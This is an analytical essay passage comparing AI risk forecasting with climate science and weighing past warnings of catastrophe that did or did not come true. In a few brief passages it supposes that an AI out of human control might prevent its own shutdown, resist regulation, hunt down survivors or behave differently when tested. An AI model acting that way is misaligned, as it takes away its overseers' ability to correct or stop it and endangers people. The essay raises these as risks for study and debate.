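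### Unprecedented but predictable

In 2021 the IPCC judged that the air held more carbon dioxide than at any time in at least two million years, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. It also judged that the Earth's surface had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other fifty-year period in at least two thousand years. Anyone trying to forecast this warming from how often it had happened before would have had no earlier cases in human history to count.

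In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. Scientists now think he overestimated the warming, but he got its direction and rough size right long before anyone had detected it.

He could do this because he understood the mechanism. Sunlight warms the ground, and the ground gives off infrared radiation, some of which carbon dioxide absorbs on its way to space. If people add more of the gas, less energy leaves the Earth than arrives, so the planet warms until the two balance again. Scientists call the initial imbalance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. A standard approximation, which Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998, is

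ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀)

Here ΔF is the forcing, C₀ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the concentration doubles, C/C₀ is 2, so the forcing is 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. That is roughly the power of a small LED bulb for every square metre of the planet. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same forcing, whatever the starting concentration.

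If nothing else changed, this would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and warming also changes clouds and melts ice that reflects sunlight. Suppose these feedbacks add f degrees for each degree of warming. The total is 1.2 + 1.2f + 1.2f² and so on, which approaches 1.2 / (1 − f) as long as f is below 1.

| Feedback, f | Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
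|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3°C |
| 0.7 | 4°C |
| 0.8 | 6°C |
| 0.9 | 12°C |

The sum has the same form as for an intelligence explosion in which each round of improvement adds a fixed fraction of the previous round's gain. Climate scientists, however, have evidence about their fraction, f, from satellites, ancient climates and volcanic eruptions. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, which puts f between about 0.5 and 0.7.

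Dividing that range by 3.7 gives about 0.7 to 1.1°C of eventual warming for each watt per square metre. The concentration of carbon dioxide was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and about 425 in 2025. The formula gives a forcing of 5.35 × ln(425/280), or about 2.2 watts per square metre. If the concentration stayed at 425, carbon dioxide alone would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 2.4°C. The warming so far is about 1.4°C. The two figures differ partly because the oceans take a long time to heat up, and partly because other gases add warming while some air pollution offsets warming by reflecting sunlight.

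Understanding the mechanism of warming did not quickly make forecasts precise. Ord recounts that in 1979 scientists estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and that this range hardly changed for the next forty years. It left about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C, where he thought much of the existential risk lay. The IPCC has since narrowed the range and now considers it 95 per cent likely that a doubling would cause less than 5°C of warming.

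This was one of his two reasons for thinking the risk had gone down. The other was that the world was no longer heading for RCP 8.5, the worst of the IPCC's four original emissions pathways, but for somewhere between the lowest two. He attributed this change partly to efforts to cut emissions, whereas the new range only showed that the climate had never been as sensitive as he had feared. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The Precipice Revisited* later suggested that "mixed" might be a better verdict for climate change too, because a run of exceptionally hot years had lasted longer than expected.

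*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues (2020), compared 17 projections from between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations. A projection can be wrong because of its physics or because people emit more or less of each gas than it assumed. When Hausfather's team corrected for errors in the assumed emissions, 14 projections were consistent. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection was too hot mainly because it assumed too much methane and too much of the ozone-depleting gases that the Montreal Protocol soon restricted.

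These checks cover only a few decades and about a degree of warming, so they give less assurance about a world five degrees hotter. But they show that a good model of a mechanism can forecast something unprecedented.

### What AI forecasters have instead

Ord splits a forecast of climate damage into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. For AI, the corresponding questions are how capable companies will make their systems, how the systems will behave, and how much harm will follow.

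Developers have made some progress on the first. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as its developers use more computation to train it. The error is roughly proportional to

(computation)^−0.05

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. OpenAI later used a similar relationship to forecast GPT-4's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. This forecast compares well with anything in climate science.

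However, Kaplan's law is a pattern in past results. Physicists can derive the absorption of infrared radiation from accepted principles, but nobody has derived Kaplan's law that way. The law also forecasts only a model's error in predicting text, which does not show which new skills the model will have or how they will be used. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software might repair them or break in. Climate scientists would be in a similar position if they could forecast the amount of carbon dioxide exactly but had no theory of how it affects temperature.

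AI forecasters also cannot easily separate the two kinds of error that Hausfather's team separated. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same radiation whatever governments decide, but an AI system's behaviour depends on how its developers train it, and they may change the training after reading the forecast. If a predicted disaster does not occur, the prediction may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it and prevented the disaster.

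Unlike climate scientists, who have only one Earth to study, AI researchers can copy a model a thousand times and put each copy in a slightly different situation. They could also test their theories on small events, as climate scientists did when Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. Hansen and his colleagues forecast that its haze would cool the Earth by about half a degree at most, and it did. AI companies could make similar forecasts about the minor failures of their agents, and a series of correct forecasts would be the beginning of a theory.

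Climate forecasts also become much weaker at Ord's third question. In one version of his climate model, the economist William Nordhaus set damage, as a percentage of world output, at 0.236 times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. That gives about 2 per cent at 3°C and 8.5 per cent at 6°C. Martin Weitzman, another economist, thought that 6°C might destroy half of world output. Physical laws can't settle this disagreement, because the damage depends on harvests, migration and whether countries go to war. Climate scientists and AI forecasters both lack a good theory of the worst damage, but only climate scientists know roughly what conditions people will face.

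### Speed, reversibility and extinction

Chatonsky thinks the dangers from AI could arrive much sooner than the worst of climate change. It may also be harder to predict when they will arrive. People emit about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the IPCC estimates that each trillion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming. A year's delay in cutting emissions therefore adds about 0.02°C of warming. These small amounts add up to a great deal of suffering, but a government can estimate the harm from waiting. Nobody can do so for AI, because another year without regulation might make no difference, or it might be the year in which somebody loses control of a system.

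AI may be easier to correct than climate change while people control it, but much harder if they lose control. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether, warming would probably more or less stop, but temperatures would stay high for centuries, the sea would keep rising, and extinct species would not return. By contrast, a company can currently switch off an AI model within hours and undo much of the damage it has done. If people lost control of a system, though, it might prevent them from switching it off, and Chatonsky argues that this would be irreversible in a stronger sense than even severe climate change.

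Climate change differs from the threat of AI because an AI system can respond to what people do. When a city builds a sea wall, the sea does not search for a way round it. Oil companies may lobby against the cost of the wall or against a carbon tax, but the climate itself does not oppose these policies. With AI, governments may face resistance both from companies and from the systems those companies build.

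Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had badly neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including human extinction. They noted that only about 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, but that about two billion might by 2070 if emissions and population both grew strongly. They worried less about heat killing everybody directly than about famine, disease, extreme weather and war making each other worse until societies could no longer cope. They did not estimate how likely this was, and asked for research that would make an estimate possible.

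Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate such risks. They argued that researchers had already given far too much attention to implausible high-emissions scenarios such as RCP 8.5. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks remained plausible and neglected. Lower emissions could also cause extreme warming if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate, and a fragile society might collapse after moderate warming.

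Both sides can be right, since researchers may often study an extreme case but choose the wrong one. Even a very hot Earth would probably have cooler regions where some people could live. To cause extinction, the resulting famine and war would have to reach every one of those regions, with nothing directing them there. An AI acting against people could search for the survivors. This makes it easier to describe how AI could kill everyone, but climate change gives little guidance on whether anyone will build a system both able and inclined to do so.

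### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman gave a reason to spend heavily to guard against an extreme outcome even if it is unlikely. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, economists multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that this total may depend almost entirely on the outcomes economists know least about.

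Suppose each outcome on a list is ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also 100 times less likely, and the first contributes 1 to the expected loss, the contributions run 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. The total approaches 1.11, so the most extreme outcomes add very little. But if each is only five times less likely, the contributions run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say the second list has a fat tail.

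Weitzman thought that a shortage of evidence makes tails fat. Someone with few past cases does not know how widely outcomes vary, and so has to allow for very large ones. This is also why two economic transitions gave such a wide range for a third. Feedbacks can also make tails fat. In the table above, raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6°C, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 6°C, so a modest uncertainty about f becomes a large uncertainty about the worst case.

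He combined this with a common assumption about money, which is that people value an extra pound more when they have less. In a standard version, the value of an extra pound is proportional to

1 / c^η

where c is how much a person consumes and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 2, a person whose consumption falls by half values an extra pound four times as much, and someone left with a hundredth of it values the pound 10,000 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows without limit. With a fat tail, the expected value of having a little more in a future disaster becomes infinite, and the calculation then tells people to give up almost everything today to secure it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He did not recommend giving up everything, but he did conclude that a cost-benefit analysis which leaves out the extremes may be badly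 misleading.

Nordhaus objected that the infinity comes from the assumption about what happens near zero consumption. It disappears if economists put a very large but finite value on human survival. He also noted that people do not behave as the theorem implies, since governments spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids. Governments can also change course if early evidence points to a disaster.

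The first objection is correct, but it does not restore confidence in the original calculation. If the list with the fat tail stops after five outcomes, the expected loss is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 31. If it stops after ten, the expected loss is 1,023. The answer therefore depends largely on where someone chooses to end the list and how bad they assume the last outcome is. The point about changing course is strong if people will see the danger coming, but weak if they might not.

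Robert Pindyck, another economist, objected that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes, and people cannot spend nearly all their income on each. Weitzman himself had listed others that might be as bad, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". Pindyck's objection therefore also applies to anyone who uses the theorem to argue for putting AI first, because the same reasoning would make a case for every other danger on the list.

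AI complicates the argument further because its possible benefits are also extreme and poorly known. It might help scientists stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill millions, so avoiding AI could also lead to extreme losses. For climate change, the insurance is easy to identify, because every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided makes the worst outcomes a little less likely. Experts disagree about what would do the same for AI. Amodei and Häggström, for example, disagree about whether going slower helps. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to fund research into the extremes and take some precautions, but it doesn't establish how much would be enough.

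### Scientific panels and rising emissions

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists volunteer to assess published research for the panel, which does no research of its own. Government delegates approve the main summaries line by line. A full round of reports takes six or seven years, but a government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it afterwards.

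The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the November 2023 summit. Hassabis had called for something like the IPCC shortly before attending that summit. Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Governments nominate advisers to the report, but the scientists decide its content. This makes it faster than the IPCC and perhaps franker, although politicians have less of a stake in its conclusions.

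The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them for a yearly summary report that informs policy without prescribing it. They are to present it at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was planned for Geneva in July 2026. Chatonsky's essay, published in June 2026, proposes an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence under UN sponsorship but does not mention the existing UN panel. The panel he proposes might report every six months, and it would also build shared tests, define dangerous capabilities and protect researchers who speak out.

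The AI panels also have a harder job. Climate scientists can measure the air and the oceans themselves, and a good measurement stays useful for decades. The companies that build AI hold much of the best evidence about it, and a test of last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's. A panel cannot fill those gaps by summarising published research.

The record of the IPCC also shows how little a scientific consensus can achieve by itself. In 1988 people emitted about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. In 2025, after six rounds of IPCC reports, they emitted about 38 billion, some 70 per cent more. More than half of all the carbon dioxide ever released from fossil fuels has entered the air since the panel began work. Governments knew the mechanism and had accurate forecasts and a remedy that Hinton considers obvious, but they still acted slowly.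 Cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

The panel's work did some good. Ord thinks emissions are lower than they would have been if people had not responded to the threat, and government subsidies meant to help the climate did a lot to lower the price of solar power. But these efforts took decades to have much effect, and Hassabis was right to fear a similar delay with AI. AI policy starts with less agreement among experts and, if Amodei is right about the speed of AI progress, less time.

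The oil company Exxon had its own scientists forecast global warming from the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that between 63 and 83 per cent of those projections were accurate, while the company cast doubt on such forecasts in public. The heads of leading AI companies instead signed the Statement on AI Risk, and Ord knows of no other technology whose makers have given such a warning. This difference might help, because governments do not have to uncover the warning. So far, though, the companies have kept building the technology, as Exxon kept selling oil.

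### Whether AI draws attention away from climate change

Some people object to the comparison because climate change is already killing people. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) studied 732 places in 43 countries and attributed about 37 per cent of the heat-related deaths there between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused warming. No comparable count exists for AI. On this view, a politician who calls AI "more urgent" offers an excuse to neglect a danger people understand in favour of one that may never occur.

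Climate change seems to be getting less attention. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) lists AI, high prices and conflict in the Middle East among the issues that have pushed it into the background in an American election year. More than half of Americans still told the Pew Research Center that climate change was a very or moderately big problem, but only a quarter thought the world was equipped to deal with it.

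That does not show that worry about AI caused the change. Prices and wars would have competed for attention anyway. Rankings such as AXA's also exaggerate how much risks compete for attention, because when one moves up the list another has to move down, even if people are more worried about both.

The closest experimental evidence concerns a related fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but remained at least as concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, and did not test whether governments with fixed budgets would move money or staff from climate policy to AI.

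The objection is strongest where the two compete directly. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and the International Energy Agency expected this to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI. If power companies burn more gas to meet that demand, AI adds to climate change whether or not it becomes an existential threat. A government could reduce that harm now by requiring new data centres to supply their own clean power, without first deciding which danger is worse.

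## Warnings of catastrophe that did not come true

Many warnings of disaster have not come true, and people who doubt that AI threatens humanity often cite them. Climate scientists, however, predicted decades of warming and were roughly right.

### The argument from old fears

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, collects examples of such warnings in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*. A sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon told his congregation that unless they rooted out printing, it would root them out. An Ohio school board called the steam railway a device of Satan, and other critics expected passing trains to stop cows from grazing and hens from laying. Before Samuel Morse tested his first telegraph line, clergymen in Baltimore preached that messages sent by sparks must be the devil's work, and Morse's assistant feared a riot. Wheeler places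 Elon Musk's remark that AI is "summoning the demon" in the same tradition.

Wheeler still wants governments to regulate AI. Governments regulated the railways' rates and worker safety rather than their tracks and switches, and he thinks they should likewise focus on AI's effects, such as monopoly and lost jobs. He concedes that earlier technologies gave people more time to adjust, since the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. But he dismissed the larger fear partly because research on human-like AI was moving more slowly than people feared. That reason is much weaker now than when he wrote, before the chatbots of the 2020s.

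Others draw a broader conclusion. Bailey's article *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) has the subtitle "Doomsayers have a long track record of being wrong." Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), finds that breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and discourage experiment. ITIF, a Washington think tank, grants in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) that if AI were like nothing before it, the good record of the last two hundred years would be "much less reassuring", but denies that AI is so different.

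Some of the old warnings were partly right. The vicar's warning about printing was fairly accurate, since printed books helped spread the Reformation, which ended the Catholic Church's hold on England. Trains did not make horses useless, but cars and tractors later did. But the preachers who blamed the devil for the telegraph offered no causes that anyone could check.

Lists of failed predictions often mix very different mistakes. Miron's *Will AI Destroy the World?* cites a committee of atomic scientists under Einstein, which warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". It then cites Ken Olsen, a computer maker usually quoted as saying in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. Olsen underestimated a technology, so if his mistake teaches anything about AI, it is that experts can underestimate AI too.

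Bailey's examples include Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds against humanity surviving the century at about three to one. Those odds still gave humanity a one in four chance, so its survival counts against his estimate but does not refute it. Any list of past extinction warnings is also subject to survivorship bias. It can contain only warnings that failed, because nobody would be alive to list one that came true.

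Malo Bourgon, who heads an American non-profit that warns about AI, answered this argument before a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). He agreed that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but said that some were right, and that nuclear weapons turned out to be real.

### Technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben has studied why people keep having the same fears about new media. Her paper *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and cinema crime dramas. Preston thought many of them consumed these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

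She divides a panic into four stages.

1. People start to worry about a new technology, usually because of what it might do to children.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, because research on the previous technology left them no general theory to build on.
4. Before they reach firm conclusions, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

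So a panic usually ends because people start worrying about something else, not because anyone has shown that the fear was groundless. Radio was probably harmless, but the fact that nobody worries about it now is only weak evidence of that.

Orben writes about media and children, not threats to human survival. She does not conclude that new technologies are safe, and she thinks somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful one. She also draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people cannot foresee a technology's bad effects while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they notice those effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

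Hopes for new technology have a poor record too. In Gardner's *The History of Technology is Most Relevant*, the historian Jeremy Greene describes a century of announcements that some new means of communication would revolutionise medicine. The predicted utopias and dystopias mostly did not come about. Anyone who uses this record to dismiss the dangers of AI should discount the promises made for it about as much.

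### Ehrlich's famine forecast

Some warnings fail because the forecast was wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, despite any emergency programmes begun by then. Famines that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, killed a few million people, which was terrible, but his forecast was dozens of times too high.

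Ehrlich had reason to worry. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, which would double it in 35 years, and he did not think farmers could keep up. Between 1961 and 2000 the population did double, from 3.1 to 6.1 billion, but the cereal harvest grew faster, leaving about a sixth more grain per person. Farmers used more fertiliser and irrigation, and planted short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

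The work that a defender of Ehrlich might credit with averting the famine was under way before his book came out in 1968. Norman Borlaug had been breeding the new wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of its seed in 1966. Ehrlich had also said that no such programme could work. He was wrong about how people would respond, which was the central assumption of his forecast.

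Some warnings about AI may project growth in its abilities but assume that nobody will improve the safeguards. That would repeat the mistake of forecasts that projected population growth but assumed that harvests would not rise. However, plant breeders had an old and well-tested way to raise harvests, while nobody has an equally well-tested way to keep control of a system more capable than its makers.

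### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs had seemed ideal because they react with almost nothing. For that reason they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

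Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start again. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Estimates of the eventual loss of ozone fell shortly before scientists discovered the worst damage. The US National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, about 16 per cent in 1979, and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. People could reasonably have thought then that the danger was receding. The next year, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The theory was right about the mechanism, but no model had predicted this loss because the modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice crystals in polar clouds.

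In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened it, and rich countries had almost stopped making these CFCs by 1996. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over the Antarctic by about 2066. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world in which CFC production had instead kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

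Governments protected the ozone layer by agreeing to large cuts in CFCs, though someone who knew only that the layer is still there might count the warning as another failed prophecy. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, argue that people who study threats to humanity should learn from past successes as well as failures in managing them, and the ozone layer is one of the clearest successes. But it was easier for governments to act because a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and scientists had already measured serious damage by the time governments agreed to the cuts.

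### The Year 2000 fault

It is harder to tell whether software repairs prevented a disaster at the end of 1999. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 99 and get 64, but in 2000 it would subtract 35 from 00 and get −35. Banks, power companies and governments feared that millions of such errors would occur at once, and by common estimates the world spent $300 billion or more finding and fixing them.

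Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but some of the failures were serious. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent about 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The computer date fault was therefore real, but this does not show it would have caused a catastrophe if left unfixed.

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point to Italy, Russia and other countries that started late and spent little but had hardly more trouble than the United States. Many small American businesses also did nothing and came to no harm. The sceptics conclude that most organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

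Comparing countries that spent heavily on Y2K repairs with countries that spent little is a good way to test whether the repairs averted a disaster, but the comparison is not quite fair. Countries that spent little often depended less on computers, and they used foreign software that others had already repaired. Testers also found date errors in large banking and government systems before 2000, and a bank that miscalculates millions of accounts overnight may not be able to fix them one at a time. Most plausibly, the repairs to large shared systems were necessary and much of the rest was waste.

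### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause the types of experiment that most worried the signatories, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

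About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They matched precautions to the likely danger. Experiments that seemed harmless needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone a few experiments. The US government turned this approach into detailed rules in 1976.

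Government scientists then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. Ordinary experiments also continued without the kind of accident people had feared. Officials relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most gene splicing needed no special permission. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

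James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. The danger does seem to have been much smaller than the signatories feared. But they had said that they did not know how great the danger was and had asked for time to find out, whereas Ehrlich had predicted a disaster. The pause on most experiments lasted less than a year, and the stricter rules a few years more, so finding out caused fairly little disruption.

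RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* includes genetic engineering among its four precedents for AI. The biologists' method depended on testing dangerous combinations inside a sealed room. Such a test is less reassuring for AI systems, which may behave differently when tested. The researchers at Asilomar were also mostly academics, whereas a company that pauses its AI work may lose customers to one that doesn't.

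### Mirror-image bacteria

Nobody has been able to test the most alarming recent warning from biology, which concerns mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules, like gloves, cannot be turned to match their mirror image. Nearly all proteins in nature are built from left-handed parts, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every part reversed. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts that in December 2024 an international group of scientists described in *Science* the dangers of creating one that could reproduce.

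The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and often cannot recognise or act on molecules of the opposite shape. The viruses that normally attack bacteria would have the same difficulty, so a mirror bacterium that escaped might spread with little to stop it. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the scientists as saying they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

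There are reasons to doubt the warning about mirror bacteria. Much of the food in nature would be the wrong shape for a mirror bacterium, so it would start at a disadvantage. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system, but could also hamper some of the ways bacteria infect cells. The warning had already addressed the point about food, explaining that some nutrients have no handedness and that people could engineer a mirror bacterium to digest others.

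In 2024 the group thought that building a mirror organism was at least a decade away. Several of its members had earlier wanted to build one themselves, but changed their minds after doing their own analysis. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not believe anyone is now trying. However, this restraint is the choice of individual scientists, and there is no general ban. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders not to make mirror bacteria, as steps toward government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for work on laws and treaties to start now, because both take years, and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback.

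Meanwhile, the obstacles are shrinking. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, found that laboratories had already built several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

If everyone refrains from making mirror bacteria, nobody will learn whether they would have been dangerous. In fifty years a sceptic could add this warning to a list of failed ones, and no evidence would settle whether it belonged there. Heeding the warning also means giving up unusually little, because most of the benefits chemists hope for, such as drugs that last longer in the body, come from mirror molecules, which they can make without creating a living cell. AI developers have no such clear line between useful and dangerous products.

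### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill.

The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts was a greater danger than the deaths in the factory. He expected it to poison people so gradually that almost every car would be using leaded fuel before the public or the government noticed. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the makers suspended sales. A committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but cautioned that longer exposure might prove harmful and asked for further study. Sales resumed,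 and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research. Its leading scientist held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Henderson had been right about the harm and about how people would fail to notice it, an early form of the problem Collingridge described.

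*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), by a law professor, describes a situation much like the one the Surgeon General's committee faced. Government scientists tell an agency head that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm, but they cannot say precisely how large the risk is. Tokson argues that this uncertainty is no reason for policymakers to put off dealing with AI. The history of leaded petrol supports him on that point, but it does not show how much an agency should give up to avoid a risk it cannot measure. That is easier to decide when there are alternatives, such as other fuel additives.

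### Why a count misleads

A sceptic could list the six warnings and report that no catastrophe followed five of them.

| Warning | What happened next | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass famine, 1968 | Harvests grew faster than population | Not on the scale forecast |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Governments phased out CFCs | Yes |
| Year 2000 fault | Companies and governments repaired systems | Partly; the extent is disputed |
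| Gene splicing, 1974 | Scientists took precautions and ran tests | Much less than feared |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody has built one | Unknown |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Officials allowed it for decades | Yes |

Of those five, only Ehrlich's was a confident forecast that events contradicted. Six hand-picked cases can't show how often warnings are right, but they show that cases where no disaster followed can teach quite different lessons.

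To decide whether to heed a warning, people need to know how often disaster would have followed if such warnings had been ignored. Suppose disaster followed 10 out of 100 warnings, and people prevented it in 30 of the other 90 cases. Ignoring every warning would then have led to 40 disasters. If we counted only the disasters that happened, we would conclude that warnings are right 10 per cent of the time, even though the danger was real in at least 40 per cent of cases.

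In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases for the European Environment Agency that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. They found only four in which governments had clearly regulated something harmless. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question. The result mainly shows that people who compile lists of false alarms are careless about what they include. It doesn't show how often warnings in general are wrong, because Hansen and Tickner excluded scares that led to no regulation, and a baseless scare is especially likely to end that way.

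The same problem will arise with Amodei's botnet forecast. If September 2027 passes without such an attack, his critics may add the forecast to their lists. Before doing so, they will have to find out whether the agents lacked the ability, developers had stopped them from misbehaving, or someone caught them trying.

### Fear of unfamiliar risks

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told the New York Times in September 2026 that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". His example is that people think airlines are more dangerous than cars, when they are not (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*). AI causes great concern, he said, because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

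The tendency to overrate new risks explains why warnings about AI find a ready audience, but it is not evidence that the warnings are false. Crash investigators have counted the deaths from flying, so Hammitt can say that people fear it too much. There is no comparable figure for AI to show that people fear it too much. People also underrate old risks. Drivers, for example, got used to leaded petrol while it was still just as harmful. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience of a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, though the technology may be no better or worse than before.

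Hammitt's point is another reason to give little weight to surveys of public worry. It applies less to researchers who have worked on neural networks for decades, because AI is a familiar risk to them.

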